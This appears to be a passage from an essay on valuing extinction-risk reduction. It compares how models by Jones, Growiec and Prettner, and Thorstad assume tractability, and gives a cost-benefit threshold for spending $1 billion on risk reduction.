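*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Even modest confidence in a future safe period greatly raises the value of reducing risk now. Suppose there is a 10% chance that risk is 20% this century and 0.1% per century afterward, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% per century. If v is the value of one century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 × 20v + 0.9 × 0.1v, or about 2.1v, which is 21 times as much as under constant risk alone. But most of that value comes from the less likely case, so the estimate is sensitive to any revision of its 10% probability.

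### What the models assume about tractability

All three models depend on assumptions about what effort can achieve, and none of them offers measurements to support those assumptions.

| Model | Assumption about tractability | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Half the risk is removable, and a year's GDP would remove half of that | Jones's judgement, with a wide range of other values tested |
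| Growiec and Prettner | The planner can pay to remove the whole risk | None |
| Thorstad | Some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, at an unstated cost | None, though the result f × v holds for any f |

The closest thing to evidence is a forecast like the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's biological risk study, where forecasters predicted that two safeguards would remove about two-thirds of the risk. Such a forecast could help set φ in Jones's equation, but setting α would also require knowing what the safeguards cost.

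Lashkari says that missing data is no reason to abandon an important problem, and a government can decide on a small budget without knowing how much every level of spending would reduce the risk. If each American life is valued at $10 million, spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million. Coefficient Giving expects to spend about that much on AI safety in 2026. It's much easier to believe that $1 billion could achieve such a small reduction than that spending 15.8% of GDP would be worthwhile. A second billion would do as well only if it could fund projects nearly as good as those the first one funded.
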